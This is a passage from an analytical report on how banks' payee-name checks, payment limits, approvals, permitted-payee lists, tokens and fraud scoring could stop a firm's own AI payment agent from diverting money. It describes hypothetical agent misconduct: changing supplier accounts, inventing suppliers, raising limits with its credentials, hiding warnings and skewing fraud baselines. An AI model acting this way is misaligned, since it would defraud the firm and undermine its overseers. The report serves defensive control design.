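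CoP takes the payer through much the same steps. Pay.UK launched it in 2020, and Crawford (2025), in *Learnings from Europe's Fight Against Payment Fraud*, names VoP among the schemes CoP had inspired. Worldline, which carries name-check requests between banks, reports in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone* (2025) that answers took about 0.7 seconds when VoP started.

The amount and purpose of the payment do not affect the comparison. Transfers of £2,300 and £230,000 to the same name and account get the same result.

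A VoP result also does not bind the payer, as the Banque centrale du Luxembourg points out, so the payer can go ahead whatever the answer. *IBAN-name check* (2023), a survey by the consultancy Strategy& with the Austrian and German central banks, found the same in every European service then running.

### What counts as a close match

European law gives examples of a close match but no exact definition. Each receiving bank decides what counts as one, using its own data and method, so the same misspelling can be a close match at one bank and no match at another.

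Some banks compare names using the Levenshtein distance, the number of letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one name into the other. According to banking.vision's *Verification of Payee* (2026), some banks accept up to two changes as a close match, some accept up to three, and others use different methods, including AI models. By a plain letter count, "Bexford Boxes Limited" is four letters away from "Bexford Boxes Ltd", which is over both limits, although both names mean the same company. "Bexford Foxes Ltd" is only one letter away from "Bexford Boxes Ltd" but could be a different company.

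Banks therefore add rules for company names. The Polish bank PKO Bank Polski says in *Safer euro payments* (2026) that it will treat small differences in punctuation, word order or legal form as a close match. Other banks require names to follow the word order in the commercial register.

The name a customer knows may not be on the account. In an example from banking.vision, a business invoices as Müller Tyre Service, but the account is in the name of its owner, Michael Müller. A customer who enters the business name will normally get no match. The receiving bank can solve this by storing the business name as an alias, although not every bank offers this and some charge for it.

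The Euro Banking Association describes several other complications for business accounts. Branches with different names may share one account, and a company may collect money on behalf of others. Some firms use virtual account numbers that route payments to a main account, and the receiving bank may check only the main account holder's name. VoP allows names of 140 characters, but SEPA transfers allow 70, so software may shorten a long name before the check.

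Comparing identification numbers instead of names would avoid most of this. *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis, recommends VAT numbers, which leave much less room for interpretation than names. According to Strategy&, older services in Italy and Spain already compare account numbers with tax or identity numbers. But checking VAT numbers would not expose a false supplier that is a registered company with its own number.

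After a close match, the payer sees the correct name and, as the Dutch Payments Association's *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)* explains, can copy it into the payment. This is useful for fixing a spelling mistake, but if an agent also updates the supplier record, later payments will match and the firm may never learn that the names once differed. Someone other than the agent should approve such updates.

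### How often names match

Nearly all banks in the euro area now take part in VoP. The European Payments Council's *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) counts 2,743 participating payment providers there in April 2026, compared with 2,959 in the scheme for ordinary SEPA transfers. Providers outside the euro area have until July 2027 to join.

IBS Intelligence says SurePay, one CoP supplier, checks 25% of all online payments in the UK. This is the nearest figure to a share of UK payments for CoP as a whole, which must cover more because SurePay has competitors.

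The first published results for VoP come from companies that run or use the service. Cazenave and Hollette cite figures from STET, which carries requests for most French banks, and give a more detailed breakdown for December and January. Worldline published its results the day after VoP started. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* covers a longer period but doesn't include the number of names that matched.

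| Source | Period | Sample | Match | Close match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STET, in Cazenave and Hollette | First month | 180 million transactions | 80% together with close matches | | Not given |
| Cazenave and Hollette | December 2025 and January 2026 | Mostly consumers and single payments, number not given | 66% | 13% | 19%, plus 2% with no answer |
| Worldline, all banks | Launch, October 2025 | Number not given | 61% | 25% | 14% |
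| Worldline, its own matching software | Launch, October 2025 | Number not given | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Latvijas Banka | October 2025 to February 2026 | 57.4 million requests | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| SurePay, in IBS Intelligence | Undated | CoP checks in the UK | 77% | 18% | 5% |

Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reports in *Digital euro project* that 29.9 million of the 34.8 million requests in 2025 were successful. This may be a match rate, but the bank doesn't define success, which could simply mean that the service returned an answer.

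The central bank also commissioned a survey of the Latvian public in February 2026, in which 68% of respondents said they had noticed the name check. Half of those said that it or a similar service had helped to prevent incorrect transfers. This shows that people read the warnings, but not how many of the transfers would have gone to a fraudster.

Worldline's two rows suggest that the no-match rate depends partly on the software. Its own module produced fewer no matches and fewer full matches than the market as a whole, because it classed many more names as close matches. With this software, a firm would see fewer warnings if it reviewed only no matches, but more if it also reviewed close matches.

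### One diversion in 10,500 alarms

The rates in the table are far higher than any plausible rate of diversion, so nearly every alarm concerns an honest payment. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 payments go to changed accounts, and that the check returns no match for 95% of those 10 and for 10% of the honest payments.

- Alarms from diversions: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Alarms from honest payments: 999,990 × 0.10 = 99,999
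- Share of alarms that are diversions: 9.5 ÷ 100,008.5, or about 1 in 10,500

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has counted diversions by AI agents. But ten in a million is close to the rate of known payment fraud. Strategy& quotes a European Banking Authority estimate that about 12 in a million credit transfers in the EU (0.0012%) were fraudulent in the second half of 2020.

Catching more of the diversions would hardly change the share of alarms that are diversions. If all ten diversions returned no match, that share would be about 1 in 10,000. Cleaner supplier records would help much more. If they cut the no-match rate for honest payments from 10% to 1%, the share would rise to about 1 in 1,050.

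At a rate of 10%, the wholesaler would get 88 alarms a month, or four every working day. Many would concern the same few suppliers with awkward names. A clerk who has dismissed 20 alarms about the same tyre business will probably not look very closely at the next one.

The firm can do better by concentrating on the first payment after someone edits an account number, because in the changed-account case the diversion starts with that edit. Suppose that 5,000 of the million payments fall into this group, that all ten diversions are among them, and that the no-match rates stay the same.

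- Alarms from diversions: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Alarms from honest payments: 4,990 × 0.10 = 499
- Share of alarms that are diversions: 9.5 ÷ 508.5, or about 1 in 54

The reviewer now investigates about 509 alarms instead of 100,009 and still sees the same diversions. The wholesaler would get roughly one alarm every two months, so someone could call the supplier each time. Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee go-live* (2026) similarly notes that a mismatch may carry more risk for a new payee than for one the firm has paid for years.

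Reviewing the first payment after a payee's account number changes only works if the list of changes doesn't come from the agent. The bank could compile the list by comparing each account number with those the firm previously used for the same payee. The reviewer also has to catch a wrong account on that first payment, because the review doesn't cover later payments to the same account.

A firm can also check a supplier record before any payment is due. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO offers an API that lets a firm's software compare names and account numbers when it adds a supplier. European law doesn't require banks to provide such checks outside a payment, although company treasurers want them, according to Cazenave and Hollette. At the wholesaler, the result of the check should go directly to the purchasing manager.

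### The Dutch claim of 81% less fraud

Supporters of name checks often cite the Netherlands, where fraud supposedly fell by 81% after banks introduced them. Since 2017, most Dutch banks have routinely checked names on individual transfers made online or by app, according to the Dutch Payments Association.

The 81% figure appears in a question that Manders, a member of the European Parliament, put to the European Commission. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reports that he said the number of fraudulent domestic transfers had dropped by 81%. Strategy& quotes the question, dates it to 2022 and attributes it to the European Parliament, which makes it look more official than it is. Oliver Wyman's *Managing Risk And Reward In Instant Payments Regulation* attributes the figure to SurePay, the company that provides the Dutch check, so it most likely comes from a business with a commercial interest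 in it.

Even if the 81% figure is right, it covers only transfers within the Netherlands. According to the same parliamentary question, Dutch banks were reporting a massive increase in fraudulent transfers to accounts elsewhere in Europe. Dutch Banking Association statistics in Vixio's *Fraud Spike In The Netherlands* (2022) show that total losses from payment fraud rose in 2021, with a steep rise in APP fraud. Fraudsters seem to have moved to accounts and methods that the name check didn't cover. Because the 81% is a before-and-after comparison, it also can't separate the effect of the check from the effects of anything else Dutch banks did in those years.

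A second claim, that misdirected payments fell by 67%, often accompanies the first, but it can't support any conclusion without a baseline and a period. British figures are more useful. Misdirected payments fell by 35% in the first year after Confirmation of Payee (CoP) began, according to the regulator's figures cited by Strategy&.

In the first quarter after some British banks introduced CoP, the value of the relevant APP fraud fell by more than 10% on average at those banks and rose by more than 60% at banks without it. This is good evidence that name checks deter fraudsters, but some of them clearly moved to the other banks, so the gap overstates the benefit for the country as a whole. A later UK evaluation of APP fraud policy did not assess CoP separately.

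All these figures concern outsiders who choose their victims. An agent inside the wholesaler can't switch to a firm with a weaker bank, but it may be able to move money out of the wholesaler another way.

### Why many firms opted out

The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, which introduced VoP, lets firms waive the check when they submit several payments as a bundle. Consumers cannot waive it, and neither can a firm that sends a single payment. The wholesaler normally uploads a file of 40 payments, so it could opt out, except on a day when it had only one bill to pay.

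In Germany, corporate customers may be able to send even single payments without a name check. BaFin, the financial regulator, said in August 2025 that it would not, for the time being, penalise banks that allow this. It did so because between 30% and 50% of the files that German banks receive contain only one payment, according to banking.vision, and many firms could not have adapted their software in time.

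Most firms that send files to Deutsche Bank have used the opt-out. Deutsche Bank reports these shares for files sent through EBICS, a system that many German companies use to communicate with their banks:

| Files without VoP | October 2025 | November 2025 | December 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SEPA transfers | 84% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Instant SEPA transfers | 81% | 69% | 70% | 67% |

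These figures are for one bank, but Worldline also saw many companies opt out at launch because their internal processes could not handle the extra step.

The bank can't display a warning and wait for a click when a firm sends a payment file through EBICS, because the connection closes as soon as the file is sent. Instead, the bank has to hold the file, collect the answers from all the receiving banks and prepare a report for the firm to download. Someone at the firm then signs the file electronically to release it. Most treasury software had no such release step. The German procedure also lets the firm approve or reject only the whole file.

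Suppose the wholesaler sends its 40 daily payments this way and each has an independent 10% chance of returning no match. The chance that the file contains no mismatches is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. On almost every working day, somebody would have to either release a file with at least one warning or delay all 40 payments.

The industry is working on alternatives. The European Payments Council, which manages the VoP scheme, planned to consider guidance on bulk payments in the second half of 2025. Deutsche Bank describes a model in which payments that match go out automatically and only the rest need a second approval. Convera announced in *Verification of Payee (VoP)* that from June 2026 it would check each eligible euro payment in an uploaded file. After a match, a close match or a "not possible" result, payments go ahead without further action by the customer.

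CoP raises a similar problem for British firms that upload payment files. Bottomline, which Strategy& calls the largest UK provider of CoP to banks, focuses on transfers to new accounts and also sells the service directly to companies. A firm therefore needs to find out whether its bank checks every line of a file, only new payees, or none. Strategy& found in 2023 that name checks were of limited use for bulk payments across Europe because correcting faulty entries took so much manual work.

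The opt-out is one of the settings that a firm should not let its agent control. If the agent decides how each file goes to the bank, it may also decide whether VoP applies.

### Who sees the warning

The rules are designed for a payer who reads the warning and reconsiders the payment. When software sends the payment, the warning is a code in an API response or a line in a report. If the wholesaler's agent collects the report, people at the firm may never see the warning.

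Connecting an agent to VoP could help it catch an honest mistake, such as copying the wrong account number from an old invoice. A no match gives the agent a reason to look again, and it might well stop the payment. But an agent that chose the account deliberately learns nothing new from the warning, and if it is allowed to override the result, the check is only advice. The bank's record of the no match could still help an investigator after the money has gone.

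People also override warnings. Strategy& reports that in the early British results, more than a quarter of the relevant APP fraud attempts succeeded despite a "no match" result. The Euro Banking Association warns that customers who regularly see mismatches over small spelling differences may start to ignore all mismatches. A firm therefore needs to put a person in charge of the warnings and keep the warnings few enough for that person to take each one seriously.

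In the German file procedure, the firm sends the file and the signature separately, so the wholesaler could let the agent send the file and give the finance director the power to sign. She would download the bank's report herself. If it showed no match for Bexford Boxes, she would call the company on a number from outside the supplier record before signing. The firm needs a written rule for this because, according to banking.vision, the procedure allows someone to approve a file even if every payment in it returned no match.

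### Account validation in the United States

American law lets a bank rely on the account number alone even when the name doesn't match, and American firms usually buy account validation from private companies. One of these is iPiD, founded in Singapore by former employees of the payment network Swift. According to Strategy&, iPiD's American check estimates the probability that a name and account number belong together, and the estimate rises the more often past payments have combined them.

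A history of past payments is a weaker reference than the receiving bank's own records. A supplier that has just changed banks has little history at its new account, so honest payments will look doubtful just when a firm most needs a clear answer. If the service adds a diverted payment to the history, later payments to the same account could also look more legitimate, as can happen with the bank's own payment history. A firm that buys account validation should ask whether the answer comes from the receiving bank or from past payments.

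### The five cases

For a transfer that CoP or VoP covers, the result depends entirely on the name the agent enters.

| Case | Name entered | Name on the receiving account | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account | Bexford Boxes Ltd | Another name | No match |
| Invented supplier | The false supplier's name | The same name | Match |
| Genuine seller | The seller's name | The same name | Match |
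| Small sums | Any | Any | Depends on the names, not the amount |
| Other rail | None checked | None checked | No answer |

When the agent pays by card or digital wallet instead of by bank transfer, the payment doesn't go through the name check. If the agent first moves money into the wallet by bank transfer, the bank may check the name on the receiving account. But that account may belong to the wallet company rather than the final payee, in which case the check will correctly return a match.

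A genuine seller also produces a correct match, because the cloud company really does own the account.

Name verification may or may not catch the small-sums case. An extra £2,270 sent to an account in another name returns no match, just as a large payment would. The firm gets a new chance to notice each month if the bank checks every transfer, but only one chance if the bank checks only new payees. If the name and account agree, the check flags none of the payments in the series.

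Name verification works best when the agent keeps a known supplier's name but changes the account number. Latvijas Banka describes outside fraudsters using the same trick: they use the name of a payee the victim knows and replace the account number with one of their own. The agent can rewrite the wholesaler's supplier record, but it can't make the receiving bank list Bexford Boxes as the holder of somebody else's account. CoP or VoP would therefore probably expose the diversion, as long as the firm hasn't opted out and the warning reaches a person who can stop the payment.

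In the invented-supplier case, the agent still can't influence the receiving bank's records, but it doesn't need to. It has entered the account holder's true name, so the check returns a match. This may even reassure the finance director, although it shows only that the false supplier has a bank account. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, who coordinates anti-fraud work and comments alongside Cazenave and Hollette, warns that VoP can create a false sense of security. She reports that fraudsters already persuade companies to name an individual, such as the supplier's finance chief, as the payee so that the name will match.

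Some banks sell extra information that might help. Rabobank offers a check on the age of an account, because fraudsters and the holders of mule accounts often use new ones. A false supplier with a three-week-old account would stand out, but so would an honest new business, and a false supplier with an older account would pass. To catch the rest, someone at the wholesaler has to check whether the firm ever bought anything from the supplier, because a receiving bank can't know that.

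## Payment limits, approvals and permitted-payee lists enforced outside the firm

A bank can enforce a payment limit without knowing anything about the payee. It adds up the amounts and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit, whether the money is for Bexford Boxes, a false supplier or a cloud company. The wholesaler can combine limits with a second approval in the bank's own system, a list of accounts that may receive money, and a delay before the first payment to a new account. How well these controls work against an agent depends mainly on whose credentials can change the settings.

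### Caps set by the payment rail

Most instant payment rails refuse single payments above a fixed size.

| Rail | Where | Largest single payment | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster Payments | UK | £1 million | February 2022 |
| RTP | United States | $10 million | February 2025 |
| FedNow | United States | $10 million | November 2025 |
| SEPA Instant | Euro area | No cap in the scheme's rules | October 2025 |

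In Britain, the central system itself rejects any payment over the cap, according to Pay.UK's *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), and each bank may set a lower limit. The FedNow figure comes from Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025), and the RTP figure comes from The Clearing House (2024), which runs that network. The ECB notes that the SEPA Instant rules no longer set a maximum. The previous maximum was €100,000, and Finance Magnates' *Europe's Banks Brace for 24/7 Transfers* gives the new theoretical ceiling as €999,999,999.99.

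None of these caps is based on what a particular firm spends. The British cap is about 440 times the wholesaler's average payment, and two payments at the cap would equal a month of its supplier bills. In the United States, the RTP cap is about 2,400 times the average RTP payment, which Mastercard reports was just over $4,200 in April 2026.

Payment rail operators have raised their caps to suit customers with unusually large payments. RTP started with a cap of $25,000 in 2017, according to U.S. Bank. When the British cap rose from £250,000, Pay.UK's *£1 million Faster Payments now possible* attributed the change to demand from corporate customers. An operator with one cap for everybody has to allow property purchases and large supply contracts, so it can't lower the cap to protect a wholesaler.

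Banks' standard limits are lower, but they depend on the type of customer. Pay.UK's *Transaction limits* shows that Barclays allows £50,000 per online payment from an ordinary business account and £1 million from a corporate one. Modulr, a payment company, gives its business clients the full £1 million by default. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit* explains that FedNow lets American banks set thresholds for the value and frequency of payments by customer segment. A standard limit can also be far too low. SumUp, which serves small traders, allows £25,000 a day, but the wholesaler pays out about £91,000 on an average day.

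### Limits sized to the firm

To get a suitable limit, the wholesaler has to work out what it needs and ask the bank to enforce that limit. It could apply per payment, per day, per month or per payee.

Suppose the firm asks for a daily limit of £200,000, a little over twice its average day, because many bills fall due at the end of the month. The room for diversion is the most the limit allows minus what the firm really needs:

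- Daily limit of £200,000: 22 × £200,000 = £4.4 million a month. After £2 million of real bills, £2.4 million of room remains.
- Monthly limit of £2.1 million: after the same £2 million of bills, £100,000 of room remains.

The daily limit leaves 24 times as much room, although it may look stricter. It has to be high enough for the busiest day of the month, so it allows the same amount on every quiet day.

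A monthly limit alone would let the whole £2.1 million leave on the first morning. If the bank enforces both limits, sending that much takes at least 11 working days, during which unpaid suppliers might start to complain. A limit per payment does not restrict the monthly total, because the agent can make any number of payments below it. It only prevents a very large loss from a single payment.

Limits for each payee could be tighter still. Suppose Bexford Boxes normally receives four payments of £2,300 a month, £9,200 in total, and the bank caps monthly payments to it at £10,000. A fifth payment would exceed that cap, whereas the firm-wide monthly limit would allow 43 extra payments of that size.

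The wholesaler may have trouble finding a bank that offers this. The limits in *Transaction limits* are mostly per payment. SumUp is the only company listed there with a monthly limit, and Nationwide is the only one with a limit that depends on the payee. It may set a lower limit on payments from personal accounts to people the customer has never paid or rarely pays. The wholesaler would probably have to negotiate anything more precise. European law allows this, since EBA's *Setting limit (daily and/or per transaction) for the execution of payment transaction* (2026) confirms that a bank can apply spending limits agreed in its contract with the customer.

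A cruder solution needs no special service. The firm can give the agent access to a separate account with no overdraft, and the finance director can top it up every Monday from a main account that the agent can't access. An average week's bills come to about £455,000. No payment from the separate account, by any route, can then exceed its balance. The director has to work out the top-up from orders and deliveries, because if she transfers whatever the agent requests, the agent is in effect setting its own limit.

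### Diversions that fit under a limit

The £100,000 of room caps the loss only if a diverted payment comes on top of the real bills. In the changed-account case, the diverted payment replaces a real one. The £2,300 for boxes leaves the firm as usual but goes to the wrong account, so the monthly total stays the same. In principle, an agent could misdirect the entire £2 million without reaching either limit, although the suppliers would soon notice. Limiting how much the firm pays out therefore only partly limits how much it can lose.

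A limit also doesn't alert anyone to a diversion that stays below it. One extra payment of £2,270 a month uses about 2% of the room under the monthly limit. Fraud monitoring is needed to spot unusual payments of that size. A tight limit can still reveal diversions indirectly, because once they have used up the room, the bank will refuse a legitimate payment near the end of the month and someone will ask why.

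Tight limits also block legitimate payments. If the wholesaler needs £2.4 million in November to stock up for Christmas, someone has to raise the monthly limit, perhaps to £2.5 million. If nobody lowers it again, the unused room under the limit in an ordinary month grows from £100,000 to £500,000.

The firm should also ask what the bank does with a payment that exceeds a limit. TSB's *Faster Payments* lists limits of £50,000 per payment and £100,000 per day. The daily limit only delays online payments, because the bank processes those above it overnight and they arrive on the next business day.

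### Who can raise a limit

The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation gives customers the right to set a maximum for instant transfers, either per day or per payment. They can change it at any time before they place an order. When an order exceeds the maximum, the bank must refuse it, notify the customer and explain how to change the setting. Holvi's *Set your SEPA Instant Payment limits* describes the notification its business customers receive, which includes an option to modify the limit.

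A notification that a payment exceeds the limit is helpful to a business owner who has forgotten her own limit. But if the notification goes to a firm's AI agent, and the agent's credentials can change the limit, the agent can raise it and make the payment anyway.

The right also lets a customer set a limit above the bank's own, according to the European Commission's answer to a question an industry association put to the EBA. If the customer chooses a daily maximum higher than the bank's, it replaces the bank's limit for instant transfers. If the customer chooses a maximum per payment, no daily limit on instant transfers remains. A firm that sets a new limit of €5,000 per payment as a precaution might therefore remove the ceiling on the day's total.

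The limit in the bank contract still applies to ordinary transfers, and EU payment law does not specifically oblige the bank to raise it on request. The wholesaler would have to check its settings for both types of transfer.

It would also have to check each channel it can use to send instructions, since banks may set different limits for them. HSBC, for instance, allows businesses up to £10,000 per payment by phone and £1 million online. A strict limit on online banking helps little if the agent sends its payments through an API with a higher one. I would want the bank to accept changes to any of these limits only from two named people acting together, and to send every notice about them to both.

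### A second approval in the bank's system

With second approval, the bank releases a payment only after it has been created under one log-in and approved under another. An agent that can send instructions directly to the bank can skip an approval that exists only in the firm's accounting system, but it would need the second log-in to get past one that the bank requires.

At one minute per payment, approving the wholesaler's 880 payments would take somebody nearly 15 hours a month. A firm could require approval only above a threshold, say £10,000, but then most of the wholesaler's payments would go out without it. It would be better to require approval for the firm's first payment to any account, whatever the amount, if the bank can offer that.

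The approver also needs information that did not come from the agent, such as the order, the delivery note or a conversation with the supplier. She can't check all that for 40 payments a day.

In a corporate banking system, an administrator usually controls the approval threshold, the list of people who may approve payments, and the rule that the creator and the approver must differ. If the agent has administrator rights, the second approval provides very little protection, because the agent controls who the second approver is. The bank can require two people for administrative changes as well as for payments, and a firm that lets an agent handle its payments has good reason to ask for that.

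### Permitted-payee lists

The bank refuses any payment to an account that is not on the firm's permitted-payee list. It compares account numbers, so the name the agent enters makes no difference.

The list that a firm supplies for positive pay is more exact than a permitted-payee list because it covers individual payments, but it takes much more work. The firm has to update a permitted-payee list only when it gains a supplier or a supplier changes banks. If one payment in 200 is the first after a change of account number, as in the name-check example, the wholesaler's 880 monthly payments include four or five changes, and the purchasing manager could easily phone about each.

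Many corporate banking systems let an administrator restrict a user to saved payees or payment templates. The wholesaler should find out whether the restriction also covers uploaded files and API calls, because an agent is more likely to use those than the screens designed for people. Large British firms can also send payment files directly to the Faster Payments central system under a bank's sponsorship, and a restriction set in online banking may not apply to those files.

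As with positive pay, the permitted-payee list gives little protection if the agent can add to it, or if a person adds whatever the agent proposes. The purchasing manager should confirm each new account number with the supplier and check that somebody at the firm ordered something from that supplier.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommend that organisations enforce important prohibitions independently of how the agent interprets them, where feasible. Some experimental evidence from payments supports this. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, tested agents built on 14 AI models in a simulated bank and found transfers to unpermitted payees in 140 of 76,842 trials without a payee check outside the model, and in none of 69,297 trials with one. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the specification being tested.

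The zero is not very surprising, since a program that correctly compares payees with a list will always refuse one that is not on it. The more useful finding is that the agents could still work with the check in place, as 25,370 of those trials contained a successful payment. When the rules allowed any payee, the same check let payments through at almost the same rate as before. Uchibeke also points out that a payment to a permitted payee may not have a legitimate purpose.

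### Waiting periods for new payees

A bank can also delay a firm's payments to a new payee, or allow only small amounts at first. Nationwide's lower limits for unfamiliar payees are a mild version of this. The delay has to come before the bank sends the payment because, as *Faster Payments System Principles* states, nobody can revoke or recall a payment once it has reached the central system.

Suppose the bank holds the first payment to any new account for two working days and texts the purchasing manager. She then has time to ring the supplier, Bexford Boxes, and ask whether it has changed banks. If it hasn't, she cancels the payment and the firm loses nothing.

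Firms can schedule a Faster Payment for a later day. The bank holds it until then and may cancel it if the customer asks. But an agent that chooses the date can choose the same day, so the bank has to set the rule for delays. European instant transfers must normally arrive within ten seconds, but the European Union's regulation lets a payer and its bank agree on a later execution time, which might allow a firm to arrange a hold on first payments.

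The important settings for a payment delay are how long it lasts, who can waive it and where the bank sends the notice. A delay is useful only if it gives a person time to act, so the notice has to reach someone when the delay begins. If the notice goes to an inbox that the agent manages, the delay only postpones the loss.

### Tokens and signed mandates

Card networks have developed versions of these controls for agents. An agent receives a token instead of the firm's card number. The token is a substitute number that works only under certain conditions. For example, the firm might permit one purchase of up to £500 from one seller before Friday. The agent gives the token to the seller, whose bank passes it to the card network. The network looks up the real card and the conditions, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment. Neither the agent nor the seller can change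 the conditions.

Mastercard's version, Agent Pay, uses tokens under delegated limits and requires a separate authorisation for each transaction, according to *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). Visa's pilot with BILL and Billtrust goes further by tying each payment to one approved invoice.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds signed mandates, which are digital documents that state what an agent may buy on a person's behalf. A mandate can set general conditions, such as a type of product and a maximum price, or list the exact goods and the total. The person signs it with a cryptographic key so that the seller and the payment companies can verify that it is genuine and unaltered.

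Unlike the bank controls discussed so far, mandates can describe the goods. If the finance director has to sign for "200 hours of computing time, £2,300", she can ask why a wholesaler needs it. A bank transfer shows her only the name of the cloud company. But nobody outside the firm checks whether the purchase makes sense. The seller checks that the order fits the mandate, and the card issuer checks that the payment fits the token. If the director signs a broad mandate, such as one to keep the warehouse supplied for up to £100,000 a month, almost any order within that limit will fit it.

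The person's signing key has to be kept where the agent can't use it, and so does the log-in that creates tokens or changes their conditions. If the agent can sign mandates on the firm's behalf, a signature doesn't prove that a person approved the mandate.

These systems currently offer no protection for most of the wholesaler's payments. Zhang and colleagues note that Agent Pay depends on the card networks for authorisation and settlement. The first version of AP2 concentrated on cards and other pull payments and left bank transfers for later. If the wholesaler pays all its suppliers by transfer, even a token with perfect conditions covers none of the 880 payments. It could move some suppliers to cards, but it would incur fees, and many suppliers will prefer transfers because of the fees too.

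Cryptocurrency wallets can enforce similar rules. According to a survey by Zhang and colleagues, a program on the blockchain can check an agent's payment against a spending allowance or a cumulative limit before executing it. This would help the wholesaler only if its suppliers accepted cryptocurrency. The survey also lists "misuse under valid authorization", which is close to diversion as defined here, among the unsolved problems of agent payments.

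### The five cases

The results below assume that the agent cannot change any of the settings and that the controls cover the firm's bank transfers. If the agent could change the settings, every entry would be "no effect".

| Case | Monthly limit of £2.1 million | Second approval | Permitted-payee list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account | No effect | Stops it if the approver verifies the account number | Stops it |
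| Invented supplier | Restricts the loss | Stops it if the approver asks who placed the order | Stops it if the person adding payees asks who placed the order |
| Genuine seller | Restricts the loss | Stops it if the approver knows what the firm needs | Stops a new seller, allows an existing one |
| Small sums | No effect | Unlikely to stop it | Depends on the payee |
| Other rail | No effect | No effect | No effect on the payment itself |

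The permitted-payee list works best in the changed-account case. The new account is not on the list, so the bank refuses the payment, even if the firm has opted out of name checks. The agent can still ask for the account to be added and give a plausible reason, such as a letter about a change of bank. A name check would then warn the purchasing manager. If she adds the account by mistake, a waiting period gives her another chance to catch the error.

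The bank cannot tell an invented supplier from a real one, so a permitted-payee list works only by making a person decide whether to approve each new supplier. This is still considerably better than a name check, which would return a match for the invented supplier. The purchasing manager has to consider each new supplier once before any money leaves, and she is the person most likely to know that the firm has never bought anything from it.

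Neither the permitted-payee list nor a waiting period helps if the agent rents computing time from a company already on the list. A limit for that payee would restrict the amount. A signed mandate that names the goods could stop the purchase, but only if the firm's payment method supports mandates and the person signing reads it.

In the small-sums case, whether the controls stop the extra £2,270 a month depends on which account receives it. A new account must first be added to the permitted-payee list, which gives the firm one good opportunity to stop the whole series. An existing supplier's account is already on the list, so the payment passes that check. A tight limit for that supplier might catch it, but the firm-wide limit would not.

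Controls on bank transfers do not apply to card purchases. A permitted-payee list can make it harder to fund a new digital wallet, because the bank will refuse a transfer to the wallet company unless that company's account is listed. The firm still has to set a separate limit for every card, wallet and account from which the agent can pay, and close the ones it doesn't need.

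## Fraud monitoring by banks and payment networks

A payment can stay within every limit and still look suspicious to the bank. In fraud monitoring, the bank estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent before deciding whether to release it. The firm supplies no list and usually chooses no thresholds, so an agent has much less to tamper with than under positive pay. But much of what the bank knows about a firm comes from the firm's own payments, and at the wholesaler the agent makes all of them.

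### How a bank scores a payment

Scoring takes four steps, which for an instant payment have to fit into a few seconds:

1. The bank's software collects features of the payment, such as the device and connection, the course of the online session, the amount, the time, and whether the firm has paid this account before.
2. Rules, a statistical model or both turn the features into a score. A rule might add points for any first payment to an account. The bank trains a model on past payments that it has marked as honest or fraudulent.
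3. The software compares the score with thresholds set by the bank.
4. The bank releases payments with low scores, asks the customer about those with higher scores, and holds or refuses the rest.

Suppose a thief with a stolen log-in sends £23,000 from the wholesaler's account in the middle of the night, and the wholesaler's own agent diverts £2,300 at its usual time of day. Both payments go to a three-week-old account that the wholesaler has never paid. The points below are invented, and real models combine features in more complicated ways.

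| Feature | Thief | Usual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar device or connection | 30 | 0 |
| Unusual session | 15 | 0 |
| Amount far above normal | 20 | 0 |
| Unusual time | 10 | 0 |
| First payment to this account | 20 | 20 |
| Receiving account is new | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 120 | 45 |

If the bank queries payments that score 40 or more and holds those that score 80 or more, it holds the thief's payment and queries the agent's. If the receiving account were several years old, the agent's payment would score only 20 and go through without a query.

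### What the features reveal about the usual agent

A bank can't identify a diverted payment from the device or connection, because it comes from the same server with the same key as every other payment. Data on behaviour during the session adds little. In a foreword to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by the British banking trade association UK Finance, the fraud-detection companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that behavioural data can expose anomalies even when the credentials are valid. A thief may move around a banking website differently from the account's owner. But an agent that sends API calls doesn't move around a website, and its calls may look the same whatever the payment is for.

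Timing is a weaker clue for agents than for people. Many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, as Freshfields points out, but an agent can legitimately send 40 payments in a few seconds. The bank has to tolerate such bursts or query them every day. Freshfields suggests giving the bank more context, including the user's original instruction. That could help the wholesaler's bank if the finance director sent the instruction directly to the bank herself. If the agent passes it on, the bank again relies on the agent's account of what the firm wanted.

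An unusually large payment is still some evidence of fraud, although weaker evidence for a firm than for a household. UK Finance explains that businesses regularly make large genuine payments, which makes fraudulent ones harder to spot. In invoice and mandate scams, where a fraudster persuades the payer to redirect a bill payment, business accounts lost £28 million of the £41.3 million total in 2025.

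The history of payments to the receiving account is the most useful of these features, because a first payment to an account stands out even if the agent sends it in the usual way. But wholesalers take on new suppliers, so the bank can't treat every first payment as fraud.

### How the agent sets the baseline

A monitoring system often judges a payment by comparing it with the customer's earlier payments. Suppose the wholesaler's staff used to pay four new accounts a month, and the bank compares each month with the average of the previous six. The agent then takes over and pays five new accounts a month. In the first month, the bank compares those five with an average of four. After six months the average is also five, so the extra account no longer looks unusual.

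A firm that changes banks when it introduces an agent is in a worse position, because the new bank has no record of the firm's earlier payments to compare with the agent's. A bank with that record could keep it as a fixed baseline. The baseline would go out of date as the firm grew or changed suppliers, and someone outside the agent's control would have to tell the bank which changes in payments reflected real changes in the business.

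In the small-sums case, even a perfectly honest baseline would not help much. Suppose the wholesaler's monthly number of payments averages 880, with a standard deviation of 30. One extra payment a month is a thirtieth of a standard deviation. Averaging over *n* months shrinks the standard deviation of the average to 30/√*n*, so for the extra payment to amount to two standard deviations, the bank needs

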